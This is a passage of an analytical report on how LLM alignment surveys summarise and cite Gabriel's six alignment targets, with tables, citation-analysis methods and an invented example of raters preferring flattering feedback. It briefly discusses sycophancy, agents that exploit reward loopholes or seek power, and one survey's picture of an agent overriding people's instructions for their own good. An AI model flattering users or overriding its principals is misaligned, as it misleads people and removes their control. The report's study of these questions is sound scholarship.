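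Nash learning instead models the probability that people prefer one answer, or one way of answering, to another. It can record the two-thirds majorities directly, and it looks for a way of answering that no alternative beats on average, which in this example means giving each answer a third of the time. Zhichao Wang and colleagues classify this as a choice between two types of reward model. But each rater in the example is consistent, and the circle appears only when their views are combined. This is the problem Condorcet discovered, and it is one of Gabriel's reasons for doubting that adding up preferences can yield fair principles.

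The paper's title may no longer include the word "alignment". The site OpenTrain AI lists it as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post Training* (2024), with a summary that describes a single mathematical framework and standard notation. That title would be more accurate, since the survey covers how to train a model after its initial training on large amounts of text, whatever the training is for.

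*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) belongs to the same technical family and cites work ranging from robot control to book summarization. *Large Language Models* (2024), a general survey, defines alignment more carefully than most, as steering AI systems towards "human goals, preferences, and principles", which Gabriel would also distinguish. The methods it then covers, RLHF and its successors, learn from people's feedback or from other models. They represent preferences well but principles much less.

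### Five targets without the sixth

Chua and colleagues come much closer to Gabriel's typology. Their chapter on alignment has a section headed "Philosophy of Alignment", but Gabriel's list is in the next one, on AI agents, just before a discussion of systems that exploit loopholes in their rewards or seek power. They write that an aligned agent might do exactly what a person instructs, or act on the person's expressed intentions, revealed preferences or informed preferences. Developers could also enable an agent to use its own reasoning to override instructions and act for humans' best interest, safety and well-being.

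This is five of the six targets in the original order, including the informed preferences that other short versions tend to lose. It has three faults all the same:

- It introduces the list as ways of interpreting how an agent aligns with human instructions. Ji and colleagues made intentions the general class, and Chua and colleagues do the same with instructions.
- Gabriel's agent serves the interests of the person it works for. Chua and colleagues' agent serves "humans" and overrides people to do so, which sounds a good deal more alarming than declining to book Dana's nights.
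- Values are missing, so the list ends with an agent that overrules people for their own good. Readers could easily take this for Gabriel's considered view, although he rejects interests as a final target.

They also leave out his objections, which explain the order of the list. Other parts of his argument appear elsewhere in the chapter. The philosophy section cites him for the point that ethical alignment requires deciding both which values to use and how to determine them. The section on language assistants cites him, with two other works, on the difficulty of keeping researchers from becoming arbiters of human values. The chapter also describes a 2022 paper by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that extends his article to conversation. Together, these passages give a fair outline of the article, except for the target it recommends.

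### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Surveys from 2025 mostly treat alignment as a stage in training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a book, has a chapter on alignment that first notes that the term's meaning varies between fields and over time. It describes the problem as the possibility that a model's output may not fit the goals or contexts its users intended. The chapter then presents two approaches, instruction alignment and human preference alignment. These resemble the lower two of Yao and colleagues' three levels, but the chapter has no counterpart to the top level, human values.

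The statement of the problem refers to users, while preference data usually come from raters. Most of Dana's disagreements with her agent would arise from this difference. The book acknowledges that the two approaches have different goals and adds that developers commonly use them together. That describes practice accurately, but it leaves open what a model should do when an instruction and a preference conflict, as when a user demands an answer that most raters would dislike.

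*LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes RLHF as a way to bring models closer to "human expectations" using preference signals. It also recommends reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a capable language model makes the comparisons instead of people, as a cheaper method that maintains alignment. How to test that claim depends on the alignment target. If the target is human raters' preferences, researchers can compare the AI's choices with the raters' choices, but if it is a set of principles, agreement with raters is weaker evidence because the raters could be wrong about the principles.

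*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) compares methods by their results. On summarization, a model trained with RLAIF beat one trained with RLHF 53% of the time. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, earned a higher reward than RLHF both in generating film reviews with a given sentiment (0.72 against 0.53) and in summarizing Reddit posts (−0.20 against −0.26).

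Figures like these measure how well a method hits a target, not whether the target is a good one. Chua and colleagues, for example, describe an early OpenAI experiment in which researchers asked labelers to choose the "most positive and happy" continuation of a text and, in another task, the most vividly descriptive one. The labelers were asked to apply the researchers' standard rather than express their own preferences, so a model trained on their choices aligned with the researchers' instructions. Whether RLHF aligns a model with human preferences therefore depends partly on what the raters were instructed to prefer.

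*Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (September 2025) credits work on human preferences with making models more helpful and safer at following instructions. This description includes a training signal (preferences), two desired qualities (helpfulness and safety) and a task (following instructions), any of which might be the target. The survey keeps its account of alignment methods short because comprehensive surveys already exist. This is reasonable for the algorithms, but readers who turn to the earlier surveys to learn the purpose of alignment may find that Tianhao Shen and colleagues put it beyond their scope and that Zhichao Wang and colleagues cover it in only four words.

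*Prompt Governance?* (June 2026) reviews research on system-level instructions, the standing text in which a company tells a model how to behave before any user types anything. According to the review, one goal of writing these instructions is to align models with the "goals and values of stakeholders", including the interests of developers, deployers, users and policymakers. "Interests" here means what each party has at stake, which for a deployer is largely commercial, whereas in Gabriel's list it means a person's well-being.

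Naming the parties is useful because Gabriel's simplest case has only one person and one agent. Suppose Dana's employer provides her agent and has told it never to postpone a client call. That instruction now conflicts with Dana's informed preference, and ranking her own instructions, preferences and interests can't resolve the conflict. Naming the parties doesn't resolve it either, because the same question arises for the employer as for Dana. The agent could follow the literal rule, the intention behind it, or what the employer would want on learning that the client has shelved the project.

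*Prompt Governance?* reviews research relevant to whether Gabriel's kind of principle would work in practice. Several studies found that stating values explicitly in a model's instructions can reduce unsafe outputs, and others found that stating priorities can help a model resolve conflicts between values. However, the review notes that written values do not guarantee the intended behaviour, or the intended resolution when values conflict, and that instructions can also carry malicious objectives. A company could therefore write Mill's principle into an agent's instructions today and sometimes get part of the intended effect, but it would still need a reason to choose that principle, and its users would still have had no say in the choice.

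### The surveys side by side

The table covers these surveys together with Chang and colleagues' 2025 survey, whose subtitle mentions instructions and intentions. "Not established" means a survey may or may not cite Gabriel's article.

| Survey | Date | Goal of alignment | Gabriel's 2020 article | His targets, as named in the account of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yufei Wang and colleagues | July 2023 | Human expectations | Not cited | Instructions, preferences, values |
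| Tianhao Shen and colleagues | September 2023 | Human values, narrowed to HHH | Not cited; several papers he co-wrote are | Intentions, preferences, values |
| *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | December 2023 | Human feedback | Not established | Not established |
| *Large Language Models* | February 2024 | Human goals, preferences and principles | Not established | Preferences |
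| Zhichao Wang and colleagues | July 2024 | Human expectation, values, preferences and intent | Not established | Instructions, intentions, preferences, values |
| Chua and colleagues | July 2024 | Instruction alignment and value alignment; HHH as criteria | Cited in four sections of the alignment chapter | Instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests; values separately |
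| *Foundations of Large Language Models* | January 2025 | User instructions and human preferences | Not established | Instructions, preferences |
| *LLM Post-Training* | February 2025 | Human expectations | Not established | Preferences |
| Chang and colleagues | 2025 | Understanding instructions and intentions | Not established | Instructions, intentions |
| *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* | July 2025 | Rewards and win rates on set tasks | Not established | Not established |
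| *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* | September 2025 | Human preferences, for helpfulness and safety | Not established | Instructions, preferences |
| *Prompt Governance?* | June 2026 | Goals and values of stakeholders | Not established | Values; "interests" in another sense |

"Preferences" appears in most rows, nearly always without an adjective. In practice it means what raters chose, whether or not they were well informed.

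## Why informed preferences and interests drop out

The surveys mostly leave out two alignment targets, informed preferences and interests. The word "preferences" alone can mean either the answer a person picked from two on a screen or her informed preference, the answer she would still pick after learning what was wrong with it.

### How often each target appears

The count below covers 14 of the surveys described so far. It omits the two whose targets the last table gives as not established, and it treats the 2024 and 2025 versions of the review by Hua Shen and colleagues as one survey. A target counts as named if the survey uses the word when explaining what alignment aims at, even in a sense Gabriel would reject. Plain "preferences" counts as naming revealed preferences. A target counts as defined if the survey includes at least a phrase about what an agent with that target would do.

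Five of the 14 surveys present several goals side by side: *On the Essence and Prospect*, Hua Shen et al., Ji et al., Yao et al. and Chua et al. The definitions column covers only these five.

| Target | Named in the 5 that compare goals | Named in the other 9 | Named in all 14 | Defined in the 5 that compare goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 5 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Expressed intentions | 4 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
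| Revealed preferences, or just "preferences" | 5 | 7 | 12 | 3 |
| Informed preferences | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Interests | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Values | 5 | 4 | 9 | 2 |

Among these surveys, only Hua Shen et al. and Chua et al. name informed preferences. Those two and *On the Essence and Prospect* name interests. Every survey in the group that names either target cites Gabriel.

Definitions are scarce for nearly every target, but informed preferences and interests stand out because surveys rarely even name them. Nine surveys name values, though only two of the five that compare goals define them. The count of two for interests is generous, because it includes the agent in Chua and colleagues' survey that overrides people for the sake of their well-being.

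These numbers are small, and the surveys aren't fully independent, since *On the Essence and Prospect* shares three authors with the survey by Yao and colleagues. A few more surveys could easily shift a figure by one or two, but they would be unlikely to close the gap between 12 and 2.

### Targets with a training signal

The most plausible explanation is that surveys keep the targets developers know how to train on. Yao and colleagues come close to saying this. They write that to align a model with a goal, developers need to convert the goal into a training target, such as worked examples for instructions, a reward model's score for preferences, or written principles for values.

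Each of Yao and colleagues' three levels also has tests. Developers can check instruction following by measuring accuracy on tasks kept out of the training data. They can check preferences by counting how often people choose the model's answer over another model's, or by using the reward model's score. They can check values with safety questions, moral dilemmas and questionnaires written for people, such as the World Values Survey. The bottom level, instruction following, has the most data. Yao and colleagues list 13 public instruction datasets, one of them with 18 million instructions.

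Informed preferences and interests have no standard dataset. Part of the reason is that aligning with informed preferences is, in Gabriel's words, "no longer strictly empiricist", and interests are "not amenable to direct scientific observation". Data on them is also harder to collect. A rater can compare two answers in a minute, but learning what she would choose if she were informed means working out which facts she lacks, telling her without steering her, and asking again. Somebody may have to wait months to learn which answer is better for her, and then separate the effect of the answer from everything else that happened to her.

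Gabriel thinks interests can be researched. He points out that people can collect data on what others believe contributes to their well-being and on what makes a human life go well, with help from philosophy, psychology and economics. But these data describe whole lives, so they can't directly provide the score that RLHF needs for each answer.

Expressed intentions are one of two other targets that fit this explanation less well. They have no dataset of their own either, yet seven surveys name them, probably because researchers treat other data as evidence of intentions. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), has "instructions" in its title, its section on whom the model aligns with starts from "human intentions", and its data consist of labelers' demonstrations and preferences. The same data can apparently stand for instructions,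 intentions and preferences, so intentions stay in the surveys without a method of their own.

Values are the more awkward case, because researchers described alignment in terms of human values well before they could train a language model on written principles, and their current methods are often borrowed from preference alignment. Tianhao Shen and colleagues write that RLHF uses human preferences as a proxy for human values. Li observes that alignment strategies tend to treat preferences as concrete manifestations of values, so a system aligned with preferences is supposedly aligned with values too.

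*Deep Value Benchmark* gives a reason to doubt this. It showed language models a person's choices in which a value and a writing style always went together, such as choosing a formally worded option that avoids harm over an informally worded one that promotes justice. It then swapped the styles, so a model that had learned the person's value would choose the informal option that avoids harm. On average, the nine models followed the value only 30% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Every model did worse than chance, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

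The models favored style when the evidence was ambiguous. They were not ignoring evidence, because the original choices fit both readings equally well. Raters' choices are probably ambiguous in the same way much of the time, which makes preferences an unreliable proxy for values. There is no reason to expect preferences to be a better proxy for interests.

Training methods explain why surveys omit informed preferences and interests better than they explain why surveys keep values. Surveys seem to have kept values partly because the field already used the word for its aim, and then found data that could stand in for them. The field could have treated interests the same way, since raters presumably have some idea of what is good for people, but it never adopted "aligned with human interests" as its slogan.

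Researchers are developing better signals for values. In *CoVal*, a project at OpenAI, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) paired contested prompts with written rubrics, or explicit criteria for judging an answer, to show why a crowd preferred an answer as well as which one it preferred. They report that scores based on these rubrics predict how people rank answers outside the original sample. Such a method might also help with informed preferences, because a written reason can turn out to rest on a factual mistake. If people prefer an answer because it "cites a real study" and the study doesn't exist, many of them would probably change their minds.

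### Space, copying, scope and disagreement

Lack of space explains very little, since Korinek and Balwit fitted all six targets into a footnote. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also names them all in one sentence, although Gabriel, its first author, had an obvious reason to include them. The survey by Ji and colleagues has about 59 pages of main text and describes a 1955 scale with six types of value, Milton Rokeach's 1973 inventory of 36 values and Schwartz's ten, so it had room for three more targets. The only sign that length matters is that the conference version of *On the Essence and Prospect* dropped the sentence about neglected interests.

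Copying from other summaries is harder to rule out. Surveys copied from one another would probably share mistakes, and these mostly don't. Ji and colleagues turn the targets into kinds of intention, Chua and colleagues turn them into ways of following instructions, and *On the Essence and Prospect* keeps interests but omits informed preferences. These look like separate readings of Gabriel. However, Ji, Yao, Tianhao Shen and their colleagues all cite the 2021 paper on language agents by Kenton and colleagues, and Ji and colleagues do so just before they summarize Gabriel. If that paper's account of alignment goals leaves off at the same point as theirs, copying becomes a good explanation for at least one survey.

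Technical scope explains more of the omissions. None of the nine surveys that don't compare goals mentions informed preferences or interests, and most of those nine are about training methods. A survey of algorithms can't be expected to cover theories of well-being. But a technical scope should reduce mentions of all the philosophical targets equally, and four of the nine still mention values. Scope also can't fully explain the omissions in the five surveys that do compare goals, since all five mention values, while three mention interests and two mention informed preferences. Scope is also hard to separate from the training-method explanation, because a survey organized by method only has room for targets that have a training method.

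Disagreement about well-being is a poor explanation for why the surveys drop informed preferences and interests. People disagree about values at least as much, yet the surveys keep values and discuss the disagreement, as Ji and colleagues do at some length. Gabriel thinks the disagreement about well-being is "relatively narrow". Even if he is wrong, it wouldn't explain why the surveys omit informed preferences, since one doesn't need a theory of the good life to ask what Dana would do after opening her two messages.

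Relatedly, some authors may not consider interests a separate target. Gabriel notes that some philosophers think well-being consists in satisfying a person's desires, and that classical economics assumes, "somewhat dubiously" in his view, that welfare comes from satisfying preferences. On that theory, an agent that gives people what they prefer already serves their interests. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) uses the word "preferentist" for a broad approach to AI alignment that treats preferences as the basic facts about people, the basic evidence about them, the basic standard for what AI should do, or some combination of these.

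Preferentism, the view that well-being is nothing more than getting what one wants, would explain why the surveys leave out interests. It explains the omission of informed preferences less well, because a careful preferentist should want to include them. Even on this view, getting something one chose by mistake doesn't obviously make one's life go better.

The counts above cannot settle which explanation is right, but other evidence could. Training methods arrive at known dates, so someone could classify alignment papers by year and target, then check whether each target becomes more common after its first usable dataset. A sharper test would be possible if a laboratory published a large set of comparisons in which raters choose an answer, learn a relevant fact and choose again. The training-method explanation would look very strong if surveys then began to discuss informed preferences without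 any new philosophical work on the subject, and weak if they carried on as before.

The other explanations are easier to test. Comparing long and short versions of the same survey would show what authors cut when space runs out, as the two versions of *On the Essence and Prospect* already do in one instance. If surveys copy from one another, the same errors should recur along chains of citation. If authors assume preferentism, that should be evident in what they write about welfare elsewhere in the same survey. One could also ask the 14 teams, though people aren't always reliable about why they left something out, and some probably never considered the missing targets.

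### A hundred people and a flattering answer

An example with invented numbers shows what is lost when surveys omit informed preferences and interests. Suppose that 100 people each show an AI assistant a job application letter, and the assistant offers two replies. One praises the letter, and the other points out that it never mentions the qualification the employer asked for.

Of the 100 people, 70 choose the praise. If all 100 knew that the letter had a serious gap and that the praise didn't mention it, 40 would choose the praise, because they would rather feel good that evening. 20 are better off with the praise, perhaps because criticism would have stopped them from applying for anything. The other 80 are better off with the frank reply.

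| What one asks (all numbers invented) | Praise | Frank reply | Difference in reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply do people choose? | 70 | 30 | +0.85 |
| Which would they choose if informed? | 40 | 60 | −0.41 |
| Which is better for them? | 20 | 80 | −1.39 |

The last column uses the RLHF formula from the start of this report. It shows how many points higher a reward model would score the praise than the frank reply if developers could fit it to that row, counting each person as one comparison. The value is positive in the first row and negative in the rest. Only the first row matches the data developers normally collect, so the language model learns to praise. If it can't tell people apart, it will tend to praise all 100, including the 30 who chose the frank reply.

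The gaps between the rows need different remedies. At least 30 people chose the praise only because they didn't know about the omission, so the remedy is to tell them. At least 20 others would choose the praise with full knowledge and still be worse off for it. Hume's objection is about these people, and more information won't help them. Somebody would have to decide that an applicant's career matters more than her evening, and be ready to justify that decision to her. Gabriel's last target also raises the question of whether an assistant may refuse praise to an adult who asks for it knowing the facts.

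A survey whose only term is "preferences" can correctly report the 70, since 70 people did prefer the praise. The survey might well identify a problem and call it sycophancy, but it would have no terms for the 40 or the 20. Without those figures, a developer can't tell whether the model needs to be more informative or whether the people who run it need to take a position on what is good for its users.

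### The case for leaving them out

One defence of the surveys is that they are meant to report what researchers do, and researchers train on preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* also says that developers rely heavily on preferences and may, for example, give users what their clicks suggest they want. On this view, a survey chapter on informed preferences would describe a research programme that barely exists.

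That seems right about chapters, but survey writers are much less strict about other subjects. Tianhao Shen and colleagues give whole sections to inner alignment and to research on models' internal workings, though they admit that many proposals in these areas are theoretical or only thought experiments. They also explain the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns the planet into paperclips. Ji and colleagues review purely theoretical work too, including a proposal for "approval-directed" agents, which seek a person's "idealized post hoc approval" of what they have done. This idea is close to informed preferences, so some of the research exists under a different heading. Yao and colleagues end with a list of things nobody has built yet, including a way to represent an alignment goal that people can interpret, and a target without a dataset would have fitted there.

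To report practice accurately, surveys would also have to give up the phrase "human preferences". The InstructGPT paper says its model was aligned to the preferences of a set of labelers, and that those preferences were influenced by the labelers' instructions, by being paid, and by who was giving the instructions. It adds that OpenAI's customers don't represent everyone who uses or is affected by language models. It claims to show that the technique can align a model to a specific group of people for a specific application. A survey that followed this example would have to put an adjective before "preferences", and readers who see one adjective are more likely to ask about others.

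The other defence, that harmlessness already covers interests, is stronger. Ji and colleagues include avoiding harm to individuals under ethicality, and Yao and colleagues let harmlessness override the user's satisfaction. The tests that Yao and colleagues list include SafetyPrompts, a Chinese benchmark that counts mental health among its eight safety scenarios, and SafeText, which covers physical safety. Gabriel treats "do not act against human interests" as a boundary on acceptable AI, which sounds a lot like harmlessness.

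Harmlessness leaves out everything above that boundary. Gabriel's list of interests includes education, social relationships and a sense of self-worth, and a model can neglect all of them without producing a harmful sentence. In the invented example, 80 people would be better off with the frank reply, but a test for dangerous or offensive content would not flag the praise. Honesty does somewhat better because it rules out false praise, but the assistant can still truthfully praise what is good about the letter and say nothing about the gap.

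Harmlessness helps even less with informed preferences, because an uninformed choice is often harmless. If a client has shelved a project but Dana hasn't opened the message saying so, her agent may keep her daily calls about it. She would then spend the week on something she would have dropped had she read the message, but a safety benchmark would record no harm.

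## Whether the surveys' citations do any work

Ji and colleagues cite Gabriel but mention neither informed preferences nor interests, two of his alignment targets. The same is true of Yao and colleagues. A bibliography entry shows only that the authors knew about a work. To find out whether they used it, one has to read the sentences that cite it.

A citation is substantive if the citing paper uses the content of the cited work, so that the paper would change without it. It is ceremonial if the paper mentions the work but uses nothing from it. Researchers have studied this difference since at least the 1970s, partly because people count citations to measure the achievements of scientists, institutions and even countries, and a plain count gives both kinds the same weight.

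### How researchers sort citations

Moravcsik and Murugesan (1975), in *Some Results on the Function and Quality of Citations*, examined thirty articles on theoretical high-energy physics from the journal *Physical Review*. They sorted the citations by four questions:

- Did the authors take an idea from the cited work, or a tool or technique?
- Did they need the work, or only acknowledge it?
- Did they build on it, or propose an alternative?
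- Did they treat it as correct, or dispute it?

Moravcsik and Murugesan called a citation perfunctory if it only acknowledged the work, and they classed 41% of the citations as perfunctory. Whether a paper needs a work it cites is a matter of judgment, so two readers could easily disagree. In a follow-up, *Variation of the nature of citation measures with journals and scientific specialties*, Murugesan and Moravcsik (1978) reported that reproducibility tests strengthened the classification.

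Daryl Chubin and Soumyo Moitra answered the original paper in the same year with six categories that don't overlap. *Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026), an experiment in citation analysis with GPT-5, lists their definitions, in which a perfunctory citation refers to a paper as "related to the reported research without additional comment". Chubin and Moitra also studied high-energy physics but found only 20% of citations perfunctory. Their sample included letters as well as articles, and their categories were different, so the two figures show how much the rate depends on the definition rather than a difference in physicists' habits. Prabha found in 1983 that authors in business administration considered fewer than a third of the works they cited essential.

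Automated methods can now sort citations in much larger samples. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified the citations in nearly 64,000 passages from 1,746 papers at three 2025 conferences on natural language processing. A language model labelled each citation based on the citing sentence, the sentences around it, the section heading and the paper's title. It labelled 21% as supporting, meaning that the cited work backs up the paper's claims or approach. It labelled 19% as contrasting, for example because the cited work is a rival method, and 60% as merely mentioning the work.

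The researchers compared the model's labels with the majority label from three human annotators and got a κ of 0.60, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the model and the annotators both used the labels in the proportions above, they would agree by chance 44% of the time, and a κ of 0.60 would mean that they agreed on about 78% of sentences. That is accurate enough to describe a field roughly, but not to rely on the label of any one sentence.

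The 60% labeled "mentioning" isn't a rate of ceremonial citation either, because the label includes citations for definitions, which a paper may depend on heavily. The labels describe an author's attitude to the cited work, not whether the author uses it. The model also doesn't have access to the cited paper, so it can't be used to check whether a summary is accurate.

One of the findings helps explain how people cite Gabriel. The works that authors merely mentioned had about 670 citations on average, compared with 322 for the works they contrasted with their own. Gabriel's article is well known in alignment research, so some surveys would probably mention it in passing whatever its merits.

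### Four tests

Neither approach quite answers the question for a survey, but four tests come close:

1. **Number of mentions.** Authors who use a work tend to come back to it.
2. **Place in the paper.** A citation among the definitions is more likely to matter than one in an introduction's opening remarks.
3. **Stated content.** A reader should be able to learn from the text what the cited work claims.
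4. **Removal.** Suppose the authors deleted the citation and everything that rests on it. Would any later claim, category or decision have to change?

Removal is the test that matters, because it defines a substantive citation. The other tests give only clues, which can mislead. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* has a passage on what AI should align with that cites Gabriel once, in a sentence naming all six targets. The passage then explains why revealed preferences are not enough and raises the question of whose "preferences, goals or well-being" AI should serve. A reader needs the distinctions in the sentence citing Gabriel to follow the rest of the passage.

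The removal test is also limited, because we can check whether the existing text would still make sense without a citation, but we can't observe what the authors would have written without the cited work.

### Verdicts on three surveys

In the definitions section of the 2024 version of their bidirectional review, Shen and colleagues cite Gabriel at least six times, including for their table of six goals, for the choice of human values as the main goal, and for the point that different groups hold different values. Judging by the number, placement and content of these citations, the review appears to use Gabriel's work rather than just mention it.

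Removing the citation of Gabriel gives a more mixed result. The review would lose the table and most of its case for choosing values over the other five targets. But Shen and colleagues also quote Russell in favour of values, and they take their account of what values are from Schwartz. Their search for papers and their four research questions would not have to change. They later cite Gabriel and Russell as grounds for recording the value that each paper addresses, but Russell alone could have supported that decision.

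The 2025 version comes close to running the removal test, because it moves the table of goals to an appendix and the argument still reads smoothly. The citations in the 2024 review matter for its definitions but contribute little after that.

Ji and colleagues cite Gabriel at least twice. One citation is in the best place in the survey, just before they state their objectives for alignment (RICE), and there they name three of his targets and briefly explain each. But that paragraph and everything after it would still make sense if the sentence were deleted. Their explanation of the four RICE principles doesn't depend on the difference between an instruction, an intention and a revealed preference.

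Ji and colleagues also compare RICE with its alternatives, and Gabriel's list would have been useful there. They discuss Asimov's laws, HHH, proposals from government agencies, and FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics), but not the six targets, which they had cited a page or so earlier.

In their other citation, Ji and colleagues credit Gabriel and Ghazavi with the term "value alignment", and they acknowledge in a footnote that other authors use it for alignment in general. This citation is more than ceremonial if they took the idea from Gabriel as well as the name. But they sort research on values into three themes (ethical and social values, cooperation between AI systems, and social complexities), none of which comes from his article. The list is ceremonial even though it has content, and the later citation is probably ceremonial too.

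Yao and colleagues are the easiest case because they cite Gabriel only once, in a sentence that reports nothing he wrote. The paper by Kenton and colleagues, which they cite beside his, would support the sentence on its own, so the citation of Gabriel is ceremonial.

If they also borrowed their definition of human values from him, no method that starts from citations would detect it.

| Survey | Mentions | Place | Content stated | If removed | Verdict |
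|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | At least 6 | Definitions | All six targets and his preference for values | The table of goals goes, but Schwartz's values and the coding can stay | Substantive for the definitions |
| Ji and colleagues | At least 2 | Objectives; boundaries of alignment | Three targets; a term | RICE and the rest of the survey stay | Ceremonial |
| Yao and colleagues | 1 | Introduction | None | Nothing changes | Ceremonial |

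Someone measuring Gabriel's influence by citations would count at least nine in these three surveys, six of them in one section of one survey.

### Accuracy and use

Yao and colleagues correctly cite Gabriel's article as an example of the research that alignment had attracted. But their sentence claims so little that it would be hard to get wrong, and the citation adds little to the survey.

A citation can also be inaccurate and contribute nothing to the survey's argument. Ji and colleagues, for example, cite Gabriel in a sentence that wrongly treats instructions and revealed preferences as kinds of intention. Their principles don't depend on the sentence, so the mistake does little harm to the rest of the survey. It does more harm to readers who take the sentence for a summary of Gabriel and repeat it in their own papers.

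The review by Shen and colleagues also hardly uses the limitations its table lists for each goal, but the table can still help a practitioner who looks up what "informed preferences" means. A citation that doesn't contribute to a survey's argument may therefore still be useful to a reader, provided that it has content.

Citations do the most damage when authors get them wrong and then rely on them. The bidirectional review by Shen and colleagues comes closest to this. They correctly report that Gabriel prefers values to the other targets, but then use this preference to justify a study of values in Schwartz's psychological sense, which Gabriel's argument doesn't support. Each statement is roughly right on its own, so the problem is easy to miss.

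### Researchers who argue with Gabriel

Some research papers engage with Gabriel more closely than surveys do. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) begins much like the surveys. Its abstract cites Gabriel alongside Ji and colleagues as evidence of an emerging consensus that AI should align with human values. Its introduction describes both as recent work surveying the field, although Gabriel wrote an argument, not a survey. Both sentences would make the same point without citing him.

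A few pages later they quote his definition of values as facts about what is good or bad and about what people ought to promote. They credit him with separating preferences from values, but object that the definition is vague and "hard to operationalize", meaning hard to turn into something to measure or train on. They want values that people can understand, that are clear enough to judge a model's answer by, and that researchers can reconcile when people differ.

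They replace his definition with one from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which values are the "not merely instrumental" criteria people use in making choices. In their example, someone chooses a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend. Whether the restaurant is open is only a practical concern, but whether it allows the intimacy the person wants shows what they value. When Dana decides about the hearing, its start time would likewise not count as a value, but standing by a colleague who depends on her would.

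Most of the paper builds on this definition. A chatbot interviews people about what matters to them in answering a particular prompt, and writes each value on a card. Participants then judge which of two cards is wiser in that context, and the researchers combine these judgments into a "moral graph". They tried the method with 500 Americans and three divisive prompts, including a request for advice about abortion. They found that 89.1% of participants felt well represented and 89% thought the final graph was fair.

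This is a substantive citation. In Chubin and Moitra's scheme it would be a partial negation, meaning that the citing paper suggests the cited one is partly wrong and offers a correction. Removing it would weaken but not destroy the case for Taylor's definition, because Klingefjord and colleagues make the same complaint about moral psychologists and other philosophers.

The objection is only partly fair. A developer can't train a model on "facts about what is good". But Gabriel says developers can only align AI with beliefs about value, and he leaves the choice of principles to a fair procedure. Klingefjord and colleagues quote his definition but omit both points. They also use "alignment target" for a data structure that developers can convert into a training objective, whereas his targets are answers to the question of what AI should conform to. A definition can be a reasonable answer to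 his question and still be useless as a data structure. Their own method looks a lot like an attempt at the procedure he calls for, since it combines individual views and they list legitimacy among its aims.

Taylor's definition also has the drawback of counting some prejudices as values. A landlord who rents only to people of his own ancestry, because he cherishes the purity of his town, is using a criterion that isn't merely instrumental, so under Taylor's definition it is one of his values. Under Gabriel's, it is a false belief about what is good. The moral graph addresses this only if other participants judge a different value to be wiser, which may well happen in a broad sample but not in a town that agrees with him.

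*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses the typology more sympathetically. In an appendix, the authors list all six targets and argue that a reward function could represent any of them, depending on how the system learns it. If the system infers the function from a person's behaviour, it is learning revealed preferences. If it also tries to correct for cognitive biases, it may be trying to recover informed preferences. The authors accept that a reward function may not be the best way to represent norms, but they think it could still encode any behaviour that people want. For some behaviour, developers might have to let the reward depend on more than the current situation.

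The model is designed to be compatible with any of the targets, so the paper's main argument would probably survive without the appendix. But the appendix itself depends on Gabriel for its subject. It also shows what a technical survey could have done with the list in one paragraph. Ji and colleagues, for example, could have asked which target each kind of human feedback recovers, which would have given them a reason to mention informed preferences and a 2015 method to cite for them.

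### In defence of the passing citation

A ceremonial citation isn't a fault in itself. Authors should acknowledge earlier work even when they go in another direction, and a survey of a large field has to point to hundreds of works and can't discuss them all. The citation in Yao and colleagues at least leads readers to Gabriel's article, which the 2023 survey by Tianhao Shen and colleagues doesn't cite. In physics papers, 20% or 41% of citations were perfunctory, depending on who was counting, and the papers aren't considered bad for it.

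This defence seems right for most citations in most surveys. It is weaker for Ji and colleagues, because courtesy to an author doesn't excuse misdescribing his argument. It is also weaker for Yao and colleagues, because their survey, unlike one on training algorithms, is about what AI should align with. They say that this question "has not been fully discussed", and they cite a philosopher who had discussed it for a whole article. Readers needed at least a sentence on how he had answered it.

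Passing citations would also mislead less if authors marked them as such. In 1965, the information scientist Ben-Ami Lipetz drew up 29 labels for how a paper relates to the works it cites, including "noted only", and thought that ideally authors would apply such labels themselves.

### Surveys that software writes

Some researchers now build software that writes surveys, and they measure the accuracy of its citations. *Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches 680,000 computer-science papers and consults 1,000 to 1,200 of them for each outline. A language model summarizes each paper's contributions, methods and findings on a card, then writes the survey from the cards.

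They score citations on recall, which is whether the cited passages fully support the survey's statements, and precision, which is whether the citations are relevant to the claims. Both scores use an automatic check of whether one text follows from another. Across 20 topics, they report better citation quality than earlier systems achieved.

These scores measure whether a citation is accurate, not whether the survey uses the cited work. Yao and colleagues' sentence citing Gabriel would probably pass on both. Ji and colleagues' sentence should fail on recall, if the checker noticed that Gabriel doesn't treat the targets as kinds of intention. If they had written only that he discusses instructions, expressed intentions and revealed preferences, the sentence would pass, because the source fully supports a true but incomplete summary. In principle, a survey could get perfect scores even if all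 its citations were ceremonial.

Language models may also leave out criticism when they write about other people's work. Liu and colleagues removed the citing sentences from their conference papers and asked six models to fill the gaps with real papers and new sentences. Between 10.7% and 17.2% of the models' sentences were contrasting, compared with 19% of the human-written ones. Where the human authors had contrasted their work with someone else's, the models did the same in 35% to 51% of cases and wrote a supporting sentence in 12.5% to 31%.

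The models' references were also harder to trace. The researchers matched 86.7% of the human references to a bibliographic database, but between 39.5% and 81.9% of the models' references, and they attribute the gap to invented or malformed references. A system that writes from papers it has retrieved should produce fewer of these. But retrieval doesn't obviously fix the loss of criticism, and a card for contributions, methods and findings has no obvious place for objections. For Gabriel's article, such a card could easily list the six targets and omit his reasons for rejecting five of them as final targets.
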